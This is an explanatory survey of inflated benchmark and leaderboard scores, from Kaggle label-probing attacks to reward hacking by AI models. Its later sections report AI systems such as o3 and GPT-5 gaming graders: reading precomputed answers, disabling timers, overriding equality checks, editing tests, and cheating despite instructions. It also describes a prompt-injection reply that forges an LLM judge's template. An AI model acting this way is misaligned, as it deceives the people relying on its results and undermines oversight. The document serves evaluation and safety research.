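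The private leaderboard is necessary because every public score reveals something about the hidden labels. Suppose a contestant submits a list of yes-or-no predictions, changes one of them and submits again. If the accuracy rises, the new label is right; if it falls, the old one was; and if it stays the same, the example is not in the public part. With 12,000 test examples, a contestant could recover every public label in about 12,000 submissions without looking at the data. Kaggle limits how often people can submit, so this method is slow.

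Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a quicker method, which they call the boosting attack:

1. Submit k lists of random labels.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each example, choose the label that most of the kept lists give, and submit the result.

If the public part has n labels, a random list scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). A list that beat 50% by luck agrees with each public label slightly more than half the time, with a probability of about ½ + 0.4/√n. That advantage is almost worthless in a single list, but a majority vote over many lists adds the small advantages together. By a normal approximation, the final list scores

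public accuracy ≈ Φ(√(k / πn))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For small k this exceeds 50% by an amount proportional to √(k/n), the rate that Blum and Hardt prove.

They simulated a contest with 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 were public. The approximation gives a final list built from 400 random submissions a public score of about 57%, although each random list scores 50% give or take 0.8 points. Using four times as many submissions roughly doubles the gain, raising the score to 64%. The final list still scores about 50% on the 8,000 private labels, because the public scores contain no information about them. Changing one label at a time would raise the public score to only about 52% over the same 400 submissions, because only a third of the changes would affect a public label.

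Kaggle rounds scores to five decimal places, but this does not stop the attack because it tolerates errors of up to about 1/√n, or 0.016 here. A contestant could also carry out a mild version accidentally by trying many variations of a model, keeping those that raise the public score, and averaging them.

Hardt also applied the idea to Kaggle's Heritage Health Prize, a $3 million contest to predict hospital stays that ran from April 2011 to April 2013. He did not have the real labels, so in his notebook *The Leaderboard Problem* he generated plausible ones from the published scores of very simple predictions. Under those assumptions, he estimated that 700 submissions might have moved an entrant from about 146th place to 6th on the public leaderboard. One team had made 671 submissions. The prize money depended on the private leaderboard, which the attack would not have affected.

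### The Ladder and later attacks on it

Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, gives a contestant a new score only if a submission beats that contestant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so most of the random lists in a boosting attack return no information. Each improvement makes the next one less likely, so the number of informative scores grows with the logarithm of k, the number of submissions. With n test examples, the error in the displayed best score is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), whereas under Kaggle's system it can grow as √(k/n).

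A version of the Ladder that needs no tuning sets the margin at s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two submissions' losses on individual examples. Blum and Hardt tested it on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality. A few teams in the top ten changed places, but the differences were not statistically significant. There had been little overfitting in that contest, so the test mainly supports the claim that the Ladder does not distort a ranking that is already reliable.

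Other researchers soon found weaknesses in the Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) points out that a contestant can defeat it by opening a new account for each submission. It also calculates that guaranteeing an error of 0.01 would take a million labels, which most contests do not have. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack in which the contestant keeps each feature that makes the displayed score jump. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) reports that another variant of the boosting attack is very effective against the standard Ladder, but that adding random noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n to the scores mostly stops it.

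Contest hosts usually forbid multiple accounts, but the rule is hard to enforce. In *How to catch a cheater?* (2026), a participant in a $10,000 contest on the platform Zindi reported that eight accounts had appeared on the same day. Each used its ten permitted submissions, and their scores were all high and very similar. The participant suspected that someone was using the accounts to work out the public answers.

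### A perfect loss without a classifier

Accuracy reveals only how many labels are right, but other scoring rules reveal more. Some contests ask for probabilities and score them by log-loss, which is the average of −ln p over all examples, where p is the probability the contestant gave to the correct class. A perfect score is zero. Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, showed that a contestant can choose the probabilities so that every possible set of labels produces a different loss.

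His small example has two items and three classes. The contestant gives the first item probabilities of e⁻², e⁻¹ and the remainder, or about 0.135, 0.368 and 0.497. The second gets e⁻⁸, e⁻⁴ and the remainder, or about 0.0003, 0.018 and 0.981. The losses for the nine possible pairs of labels are then:

| | Second item in class 1 | Second item in class 2 | Second item in class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
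| First item in class 1 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 1.01 |
| First item in class 2 | 4.50 | 2.50 | 0.51 |
| First item in class 3 | 4.35 | 2.35 | 0.36 |

If the server reports a loss of 3.00, the first item must be in class 1 and the second in class 2.

Whitehill tried the method on a 2017 Kaggle contest run by Intel and MobileODT, in which contestants sorted cervical scans into three categories. In the first stage, the server reported the exact loss on all 512 test images up to five times a day. He probed a few images at a time and gave every other unknown image a probability of one third for each category, so that those images added a known amount to the total. Six images have 3⁶ = 729 possible labellings, few enough for a computer to check them all. He could not probe seven at once because he found no set of probabilities that kept the 2,187 possible losses far enough apart.

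After 98 rounds, Whitehill had recovered all 512 labels. His log-loss was 0.00000 and he ranked 4th out of 848, tied with several others, without having trained a classifier. The organisers based the final ranking on a larger test set that included the 512 images. His entry gave every class equal probability for the other three quarters of that set, and he fell to 225th.

A log-loss of 0.00000 is harder to achieve honestly than 100% accuracy. A classifier that got every image right but was only 99% confident each time would score 0.01005. For the displayed loss to be zero, it would have to give the correct class a probability above 99.9995% on average, which is hardly credible for medical scans. Whitehill did not know whether the contestants tied with him had cheated, but their scores alone were good reason to ask. He proposed ranking contestants only on examples the server had never used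 for feedback.

### A believable false score and hundreds of perfect ones

Contestants who use the public leaderboard normally do not seem to inflate their scores much. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle contests and found little overfitting. Among the best submissions, the effect was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy. The few exceptions mostly had unusual or very small test sets, including one with only 90 public examples. Because the method relies on a gap between the two scores, it can't detect a contestant who has the answers to both the public and private test sets.

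Entrants in a contest for the Malaysian pet adoption site PetFinder.my had to predict how quickly pets would find homes. PetFinder.my (2019) announced the winners on 10 April, after a three-month contest with entries from 2,000 teams. A team called BestPetting won the first prize of $10,000. Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal* reports that Benjamin Minixhofer, who had come sixth, volunteered to build the winning programs into the site. Nine months after the contest, he found test answers hidden in BestPetting's code.

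The team had probably scraped the answers from Kaggle or from PetFinder.my. Its program stored them encoded and decoded them through layers of functions with ordinary names such as "get_dict". It used the real answer for only one pet in ten, to keep the final score "realistic", according to Andy Koh, the founder of PetFinder.my.

Minixhofer calculated that the entry would have scored about 0.4275 without the answers and come roughly 100th. Vice gives the winning score as 0.912 out of 1, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of its account, because correct answers for a tenth of the pets should raise a score of 0.43 to only about 0.48. A score near 0.48 also fits better with Koh's explanation, since 0.912 would have looked very unrealistic.

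Kaggle permanently banned Pavel Pleskov, the team member it considered mainly responsible, and he lost his job at the software company H2O.ai. He apologised and promised to return the prize money, saying that he had wanted Kaggle points, not cash. Minixhofer argued that Kaggle should make winners publish their code, which would let many people make the check that had exposed BestPetting. The rules required an open-source licence, but a team could comply without showing the code to anyone outside the contest.

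Entrants in Kaggle's practice contest on the Titanic have made no effort to hide copied answers. The contest asks beginners to predict which passengers survived, although the real passenger lists are public. *Titanic Challenge* (2025), a personal blog post, summarises a leaderboard of 16,172 entries. The median score was 0.775 and a score of 0.797 was enough for the top 5%, yet the first few hundred entries all scored 1.0. Perfect scores were already common in March 2023, when *Titanic Competition in Kaggle* (2023) found about as many of them as scores of zero. In that analysis, a submission made by following the tutorial scored 0.77511, roughly the 2025 median.

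If a model had a 90% chance of classifying each of the 418 test passengers correctly, independently, its chance of a perfect score would be about 10⁻¹⁹. Families travelled together, so the cases are not fully independent, but it is still safe to conclude that the perfect scores did not come from prediction alone. Other users reached the same conclusion without calculating anything. A similar case arose on the contest site DrivenData, where the leader of one contest had a log-loss of 0. A user in the forum thread *Leaderboard performance* pointed out that the data came from a public repository and concluded that the leader had copied the labels.

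An evaluator can learn only so much by looking for perfect scores, because someone with the full answer key can choose any score, and anyone who wants a prize has a reason to choose a believable one. The evidence against BestPetting's result came from the code, after the result had survived the private leaderboard and nine months of public display.

Some impossible scores on contest leaderboards come from errors in the leaderboard rather than from cheating. In *Is F1 score on the leaderboard bug free*, an AIcrowd user noticed that the leading entry had an F1 score above 1, the maximum for that measure. The organisers had switched the main score from F1 to log-loss, and the leaderboard had become inconsistent. They corrected the display.

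Contests nevertheless have an advantage over fixed benchmarks, because organisers can keep supplying new tasks. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) recommends them as a model for testing generative AI for this reason. It proposes treating an evaluation as leaked as soon as anyone shares it online or sends it over a network. By that rule, the Titanic contest could never measure skill, and the PetFinder contest would have needed answers that were not available anywhere online.

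### One reply to every question

Open-ended requests, such as asking for an email or advice, have no answer key, so many benchmarks for them use a language model as judge. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a version of GPT-4 compares the tested model's reply to each of 805 instructions with a reference reply and chooses the better one. The main result is a win rate adjusted for length, because judges tend to favour long replies.

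Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tested language-model judges with null agents that gave the same reply to every instruction. They first tried to persuade the judge with replies described in their own text as accurate, relevant and complete, but these won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0. They then wrote a reply that attacked the format of the judge's prompt.

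The judge's prompt places the instruction and the two competing replies in a fixed template. The cheating reply contains text that imitates the end of its own slot, an instruction to ignore the earlier material, and a forged copy of the template in which the instruction is "Output nothing" and both replies are empty. A judge that mistakes the forgery for the real comparison has two equally good replies to compare and tends to choose the first, which the forgery assigns to the null agent. The reply also works when the benchmark presents the two models in the opposite order.

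To strengthen the attack, Zheng and colleagues added a string of near-gibberish at the start. They changed it at random, piece by piece, and kept the changes that made the judge more favourable. They used instructions from a different public dataset, so the attack did not depend on seeing the test questions. The same approach worked on Arena-Hard-Auto, which also compares replies in pairs, and on MT-Bench, where the judge gives marks from 1 to 10:

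| Benchmark | Instructions | Handwritten constant reply | With optimised opening | Best verified model before October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-adjusted win rate | 805 | 76.8% | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 500 | 67.2% | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, average mark | 80 | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The null agent's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 76.9% without the length adjustment. The adjustment was meant to make the benchmark fairer, but it raised that rate because the agent's reply was short.

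The attack also worked when two Llama 3 models replaced GPT-4 as judges, but only after Zheng and colleagues optimised the reply. The handwritten version won less than 3% of comparisons, possibly because the Llama models were worse at following the instructions hidden in it. The optimised version won about 95%, and over 99% when it was optimised on the actual test instructions.

They also tried two defences, and both failed. One was to keep the judge's exact prompt secret and publish only paraphrases. Replies optimised on the paraphrases still won 92.1% of comparisons under the original prompt, with a Llama model as judge. The other was a filter for unnatural text, which rejected passages if the probability a small language model assigned them was too low. The filter had to be loose enough to let through all of the reference model's replies, and it let through the handwritten attack as well.

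Only the AlpacaEval score was far enough above the other entries to look suspicious. On Arena-Hard-Auto, 83.0% looks like a good model's score. Anyone who read two of the null agent's replies would have caught it, because they are identical and irrelevant, but a real cheat could be less obvious. Zheng and colleagues also appended the attack to genuine answers from GPT-3.5 and reached win rates above 90% with open-weight judges. A check for repeated replies would miss this more practical form of the attack, but a null agent is still a good way to test a judge before a benchmark opens.

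In a contest on AIcrowd, the first-placed entry in one task had an accuracy of 1.00. A participant, tereka, asked in *Is there any leaked in public leaderboard?* whether the test data had leaked. An organiser replied that the cause was prompt injection, meaning text that a language model mistakes for instructions. The organisers were discussing clearer rules and technical countermeasures with Meta, and they reserved the right to disqualify such entries. The participant was right to distrust the score, but removing leaked data would not have fixed the problem. Injection into a judge's prompt was also among the flaws that automated attacks on benchmarks targeted in 2026.

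### Hardt's later view

Hardt has since written a book on benchmarks, and he views them more favourably than his work on leaderboard attacks might suggest. In an essay published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Researchers put test sets on the internet and used them for years, although statistical theory required locking them away, and the field still progressed. He explains this by arguing that rankings are much more reliable than scores. A model's accuracy on one dataset does not carry over even to a similar one, but the order of the models usually does. When researchers retrained the main ImageNet-era models on ImageNot, a dataset built to differ from ImageNet in everything but size, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

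Hardt thinks language models have weakened this defence. A worse model may rank higher because it was trained more on similar tasks, and nobody outside the company that built it knows how much of that training it had. He suggests giving every model the same task-specific training before comparing them. In rankings that combine many tasks, adding a weak model can also change the order of the leaders.

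He is also pessimistic about language-model judges. They favour their own output, and statistical methods that use a small set of human verdicts can correct only part of this bias. If the tested model is at least as good as the judge, even unlimited model judgements with the best possible correction help no more than doubling the number of human verdicts, for example from 500 to 1,000. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) summarises his view as a belief that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable.

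The evidence for stable rankings comes from researchers who were trying to build better models, and it does not cover entries that attack the grader. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, giving the same reply to every question would have ranked first on AlpacaEval 2.0.

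## Code tests and GPU speed records, 2025

Some benchmarks score a program's speed by dividing the time a standard program takes by the time the new one takes. These scores have no fixed maximum and are limited only by the hardware's speed. In 2025, benchmarks of this kind, and others that grade code with tests, gave high scores to programs that had done little or none of the work.

### Sakana's CUDA Engineer

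A GPU kernel is a small program that runs an operation, such as matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor. Fast kernels make AI models cheaper to train and run, but few people can write them well. KernelBench tests whether language models can write fast kernels. In each of its 250 tasks, the model is given an operation written in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, and has to write a kernel that produces the same output faster.

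*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presented a system that the Japanese company Sakana AI built to write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. Several language models propose kernels, and an evolutionary search keeps fast ones that pass a correctness check. The paper, dated 20 February, reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's for 186 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 times among them. It reported speedups of 50 times or more for a few operations, and the company advertised gains of 10 to 100 times.

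Sakana had released the kernels, so outsiders could inspect them. By 24 February the newsletter Import AI (2025) had reported that a Twitter user had inspected them and that some were bogus, because the system had found a way to cheat the evaluation. Sakana confirmed this in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The system had used a memory exploit in the evaluation code to avoid the correctness check in a number of cases, and had found other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana apologised, said it had strengthened the harness and promised a revised paper.

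In September, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) published the replacement, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They ran a newer version of the system on KernelBench's 200 easier tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13, or 1.49 without the tasks they judged to be compromised. They also showed kernels that passed KernelBench's checks with fake speedups of 50 to 120. Sakana AI now shows the new paper's abstract on the project's web page, without the old speed claims.

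In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, Hari, Balaji and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) later reviewed Sakana's original kernels for 59 KernelBench tasks. For each task, they had a language model inspect the fastest supposedly correct kernel. If the model rejected it, they moved on to the next fastest. They found an acceptable kernel for 52 tasks, and the average speedup was 1.13. The model could have made mistakes, and 59 tasks are only part of the benchmark, but the result suggests that the real gains from Sakana's system were modest.

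### A kernel that did nothing

*KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's account of repairs to the benchmark, describes a memory fault of the same general kind. The harness checks a kernel by running the PyTorch version to get the right answer, then running the kernel and comparing the two outputs. When a program requests GPU memory for its output, the system can supply a block that another program has just finished using. The system normally leaves the old contents in place because clearing them takes time.

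In this case the memory's old contents were the right answer. A kernel could request space for its output, compute nothing and return the block unchanged. The harness then compared the right answer with itself and recorded a pass with a running time close to zero. Such a kernel is a null agent, so running one deliberately would have exposed the fault. Filling the memory with junk before each kernel runs would prevent these false passes.

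The timer could also be wrong. A GPU works independently of the processor that gives it instructions, so a harness has to wait for the GPU to finish before it stops the clock. The lab found kernels that ran in one queue of GPU work while the harness timed another, so the output was correct but the clock stopped too early.

Some tasks had answers that were too easy to guess. If every correct output is within 0.01 of zero and the grader tolerates errors of that size, a kernel can pass by returning zeros. Lange, Sun and colleagues excluded such tasks and tasks whose output hardly changed with the input.

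The lab repaired many of the tasks and added more varied test inputs. It also enlarged the smallest problems, some of which had run so briefly that most of the measured time was the fixed time needed to start a kernel. It still recommends reading the code of any high-scoring kernel, because new exploits kept appearing after it patched the known ones. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated cycle of attack and repair has since cut the success rate of attacks on KernelBench from 62% to 0%.

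### A lower bound on running time

An evaluator can often recognise a false speed record without finding the fault. Every kernel has to read its input from memory, do some arithmetic and write its output. Even if it does all of this at once with perfect efficiency, it can't finish before the slower of the two activities:

minimum time = max(operations / peak arithmetic rate, bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

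Both rates are on the manufacturer's specification sheet. The Stanford lab's example is the multiplication of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an Nvidia H100, with each number stored in two bytes:

1. The kernel must read two matrices and write one, which moves 3 × 4,096² × 2 bytes, or about 100 megabytes.
2. The H100 moves up to 3.35 terabytes per second, so the memory traffic takes at least 0.03 milliseconds.
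3. The multiplication needs 2 × 4,096³ operations, or about 137 billion.
4. The H100 does up to 990 trillion such operations per second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds.

Any reported time below 0.138 milliseconds is therefore false. No real kernel reaches peak efficiency, so the lab advises investigating even a time that equals the limit.

The same calculation can show that a huge speedup is possible. One of the operations for which Sakana initially reported a speedup of 50 times or more was multiplication by a diagonal matrix, which is zero except along one diagonal. PyTorch's version in KernelBench does a full matrix multiplication, but multiplying each row of the other matrix by one number gives the same result. For matrices of the same size, stored in KernelBench's four-byte format, the full multiplication takes at least 2 milliseconds at the H100's peak rate of about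 67 trillion operations per second. The shortcut is limited by memory traffic and could take as little as 0.04 milliseconds. A legitimate kernel could thus be about 50 times as fast because the baseline does so much unnecessary work. Lange, Sun and colleagues excluded this task and others like it, so part of the fall from 3.13 to 1.49 reflects poor baselines rather than cheating.

The bound is valid only if its assumptions about the work required are correct. The H100 does arithmetic about 15 times faster on two-byte numbers than on four-byte ones, so a kernel that converts its data to two-byte numbers can legitimately beat a bound calculated for four-byte ones. Hari and colleagues calculate the bound from the two-byte rate, and they allow for measurement error by flagging only results more than 10% below it.

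A harder case is a KernelBench task whose answer is always zero. It multiplies matrices, keeps only the largest number in each row, subtracts the row's mean, which is now that same number, and applies a function that turns zero into zero. A kernel that skips the multiplication and writes zeros is therefore correct for every input, yet it runs faster than any bound that includes the multiplication. Hari and colleagues acknowledge that this is arguably a valid optimisation, but they dropped the task. That seems right, since the task can't measure how well a model writes a matrix multiplication.

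Most cheating kernels are too slow to break the physical limit. In Hari and colleagues' experiments, a typical cheat skipped one step of the computation or returned a stored answer, and few of these broke the limit. To detect cheating, the researchers relied mainly on a language model that read the code, plus a program that detected kernels made only of existing library calls. With one set of tools, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 appeared to reach an average speedup of 5.34, but this fell to 2.85 after they removed the attempts flagged by these checks. The average would have been 7.46 if every kernel had run exactly at the physical limit, so the inflated score could not have been rejected as physically impossible.

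When Hari and colleagues told the smaller GPT-5-mini not to cheat, attempts that only called library functions fell from 345 to 51 in one set-up, but other forms of cheating rose from 50 to 95.

### How failed code passes its tests

A faulty comparison can also give full marks to ordinary code. Many harnesses run the submitted code in the same process as the tests, so the code can end the run early with an exit code of zero. If the harness checks only the exit code, this counts as a pass. Also requiring a result from every expected test makes a false pass harder to get.

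An OpenAI model devised a similar trick during training. Rogero (2026) quotes its reasoning in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Because the tests only called the program's main function and checked what it returned, the model's plan was to skip the real work and report success immediately whenever the input was empty.

Another trick is to override the equality comparison. Python, the language of most of these benchmarks, lets a programmer define a new type of object and decide what happens when it is compared with something else. A test usually checks whether the submitted function's output equals the expected value, so a function that returns an object defined as equal to everything passes every such test. A grader can avoid this by accepting only plain numbers and text, or by saving the output to a file and comparing it in a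 separate process.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied how learning such exploits affects a model's behaviour elsewhere. According to Rogero's summary, models that learned to exploit their training tasks became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable worked better, although later research found gaps in that method too. A faulty grader can therefore do more harm when used in training than when used only to produce a published score.

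Models do not always learn these exploits easily. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers trained models by reinforcement learning with a deliberately insecure grader but could not produce high rates of cheating in any run within their budget. Many of the apparent cheats were genuine but buggy solutions that passed because the tests were incomplete. The researchers switched to training models directly on examples of exploits.

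### METR's study of o3

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, found the same tricks in a commercial model. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), published on 5 June, describes several runs by OpenAI's o3:

- Asked for a fast GPU kernel, o3 wrote code that searched the running program for the right answer, which the grader had already computed, and returned it. The code also disabled the instruction that makes the timer wait for the GPU, so it seemed to run almost infinitely fast.
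- On another task, o3 returned an object holding a single number and redefined equality so that the grader compared 1 with 1.
- Asked to build a system for solving programming-contest problems, it replaced the grader with a function that always reported success. Its accuracy was then 100%, whatever the solutions contained.

How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the benchmark. METR found that it cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Luo and colleagues put the RE-Bench rate at 30.4%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run.

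METR suggests the difference may arise because o3 could see the entire scoring function on RE-Bench. That made the function easier to bypass and may have drawn the model's attention to the possibility of bypassing it. METR also mentions that the RE-Bench tasks may be harder and that the two benchmarks used different scaffolds. It did not test these explanations separately.

METR also searched the two benchmarks differently. RE-Bench scores have no fixed maximum, so METR's staff looked for unusually high scores and read those runs. Where they found cheating, they read every other run in the same group of tasks and found many more attempts, most of which they had presumably missed because the attempts hadn't raised the score. Honest runs on HCAST can also reach the maximum score of 1, so METR had another model read the outputs and flag suspicious ones for review. Some of the gap may therefore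 reflect a more thorough search on RE-Bench. The 30.4% also includes failed attempts, so it is not the share of false scores.

METR compared the two methods on RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both found the same two cases of cheating. The detection model also found two that the search for high scores missed, and the search found one that the detection model missed. The search therefore caught three of the five known cases. That is useful for a check that takes so little effort, but with five cases the proportion is very uncertain, and both methods could have missed others.

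Unlike the boat that circled the lagoon in CoastRunners, o3 could recognise what the task's designer wanted. METR asked it ten times whether its plan for the GPU kernel matched the user's intention, and it answered no every time. METR also tried adding instructions to one task, with 20 runs for each version. Rogero reproduces the results:

| Added instruction | Share of runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
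|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Please do not cheat | 80% |
| Please do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will support Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The differences between rows could be chance, since there were so few runs, but none of the instructions came close to stopping the behaviour. People who attempted METR's tasks were paid more for higher scores, yet METR knew of only one who had cheated in a comparable way.

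### ImpossibleBench

The rates in METR's study depend on someone recognising each cheat. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) mostly avoids this problem by setting tasks that no honest program can pass, so even one pass is evidence of a shortcut.

Zhong and colleagues took 103 programming problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified and made two impossible versions of each. The one-off version changes the expected answer in one test, for example from 4 to 5. The conflicting version keeps the original test and adds a second that requires a different answer for the same input. A language model wrote the changes. For the SWE-bench tasks, they then ran the reference solution and an empty patch, and discarded any version that either one passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off versions and 3.4% of the conflicting ones.

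In the main experiments, models could read and edit the tests but had instructions not to change them, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the task. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off versions of the SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting versions, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks.

Some models edited the tests, and others wrote code that recognised a particular test or counted how often it had been called. In one case GPT-5 had to make an error code equal two different strings, so it wrapped the error code in an object that equalled any string, the same trick o3 had used on METR's grader. Editing tests was the main method in more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods.

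The conflicting versions provide the stronger evidence, so the 54% is a safer measure of GPT-5's cheating than the 76%. In a one-off task, a model may believe that the test shows what the user really wants, especially if the bug report is vague. Claude Opus 4.1 justified one wrong change as preserving compatibility with older code, and Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had misunderstood the task or invented an excuse. Misunderstanding cannot explain a pass on a conflicting task, because one value cannot equal two different strings.

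Changes to the instructions and the set-up had large effects on the conflicting versions:

| Change | Tasks | Model | Passes before | Passes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and call for a human | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
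| Option to stop and call for a human | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

METR found that instructions hardly helped, but it mostly told o3 what to avoid. The strict instructions in the first row may have worked better because they gave the model something else to do, which was to stop and report the faulty test. They worked much less well on the SWE-bench tasks until the model had a formal way to end the attempt, though that option did little for Claude Opus 4.1.

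Hiding the tests reduced passes almost to zero, but it also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved those scores and stopped the models from editing the tests, though they could still write code that treated a test as a special case. Hidden tests are less useful for detecting cheating afterwards. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that the coding agents Codex and Claude Code cheated openly, but that extra tests the agents had not seen did little to help detect it.

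Language models acting as monitors caught 86 to 89% of the cheating on the LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42 to 65% on the longer SWE-bench tasks. Impossible tasks are a good way to measure how much cheating a monitor misses because the right verdict is known in advance.

### Later models

Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The evidence from 2026 is also mixed. According to Rogero, METR reported early in the year that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of the coding benchmark MirrorCode. In June, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had run on its main set of software tasks, and it did not consider the resulting scores a reliable measure of the model's ability. Sol's methods included hiding exploits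 in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. On another benchmark, SpecBench, stronger models cheated less. Luo and colleagues found that cheating on SWE-Bench Pro rose over several generations and then dropped to 11% of passed tasks for Claude Fable 5.1 and none for GPT-6 Astra.

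## Agent benchmarks that passed empty or copied answers, 2025 to early 2026

KernelBench and LiveCodeBench test the writing of a piece of code, while agent benchmarks test whole jobs, such as changing a flight booking, finding a fact on a website or repairing a server. The agent gets a computer, tools and often a network connection, and each of these added a new way to produce a false score. Many harnesses run the tests on the computer the agent has just used, so the agent may be able to read the answers or change the tests. It can also find existing solutions through its tools and network connection, and tasks that use live websites can break when those sites change.

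Grading also changed, because a task such as booking a flight has no written answer to compare with a key. The grader instead checks the state the agent leaves behind, such as database records or the contents of a web page, so an agent gets credit for any sensible route to the right result. But some tasks are already in the right state before the agent starts.

### An examination of ten benchmarks

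Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, looked for such faults in ten agent benchmarks. They started with 78 benchmarks that eight leading AI companies had used between January 2024 and March 2025 or that had won academic awards. They narrowed these to 17 popular ones for agents, then chose ten that had public code and covered a range of abilities and grading methods. They scored the ten against a checklist and ran experiments to measure the faults they found.

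Task validity means that a system can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the system completed the task. Seven of the ten benchmarks failed on task validity, seven failed on outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results.

These counts mix serious faults with minor ones. MLE-bench, a set of machine learning contests from Kaggle, failed on task validity only because its instructions did not give the versions of tools such as Python. An agent could pass more than a third of τ-bench's airline tasks by doing nothing, but τ-bench still got full marks for task validity because Zhu and colleagues scored that fault under outcome validity. The measured errors in agents' scores are more informative, and *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, the team's summary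 for general readers, puts them at between 1.6% and 100%.

### Full marks for doing nothing

τ-bench tests customer service agents. A simulated customer asks an airline or a shop for help, and the agent has to follow the company's rules while it looks up and changes records in a database. The grader compares the final database with the correct one and, for some tasks, searches the agent's replies for required text.

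Some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the ticket, finds that it can't be refunded and refuses, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged, and the grader can't tell the two apart. Zhu and colleagues tested a null agent that stopped immediately and another agent that printed the entire database:

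| Agent | Airline tasks passed | Shop tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 38% | 6.0% |
| Prints the whole database | 40% | 9.6% |

An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 35% on the airline tasks, less than the null agent. In *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, a talk on the same work, Zhu also reports 35% for o3-mini-high, a later OpenAI model trained to reason before answering.

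Printing the database worked because the grader searched for the required text and ignored everything around it. Zhu and colleagues list this as a separate fault that inflates scores by 40%, but 38 of those 40 points come from tasks that an agent could already pass by doing nothing. Printing the database added only two points on the airline tasks.

Counting only the tasks that an agent completes in every one of several attempts would have widened the null agent's lead over real agents. The null agent does the same thing each time, so its score would stay at 38% for any number of attempts. An agent with an independent 35% chance of success on each attempt would complete only 1.5% of tasks in all of four attempts. Real agents' scores would fall less than that, because they find some tasks consistently easy.

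Subtracting 38 points from every score would not correct the results, because real agents do not get those points automatically. An agent that tries to help can fail these tasks by granting a refund it should have refused. It would be better for the grader to check that the agent looked up the ticket and told the customer why it was refusing.

A score of 38% on a hard benchmark looks ordinary unless the evaluator knows that the agent did nothing. But only one of the ten benchmarks, GAIA (a set of questions for general assistants), had published a result for anything Zhu and colleagues counted as a trivial agent, and that agent was a search engine.

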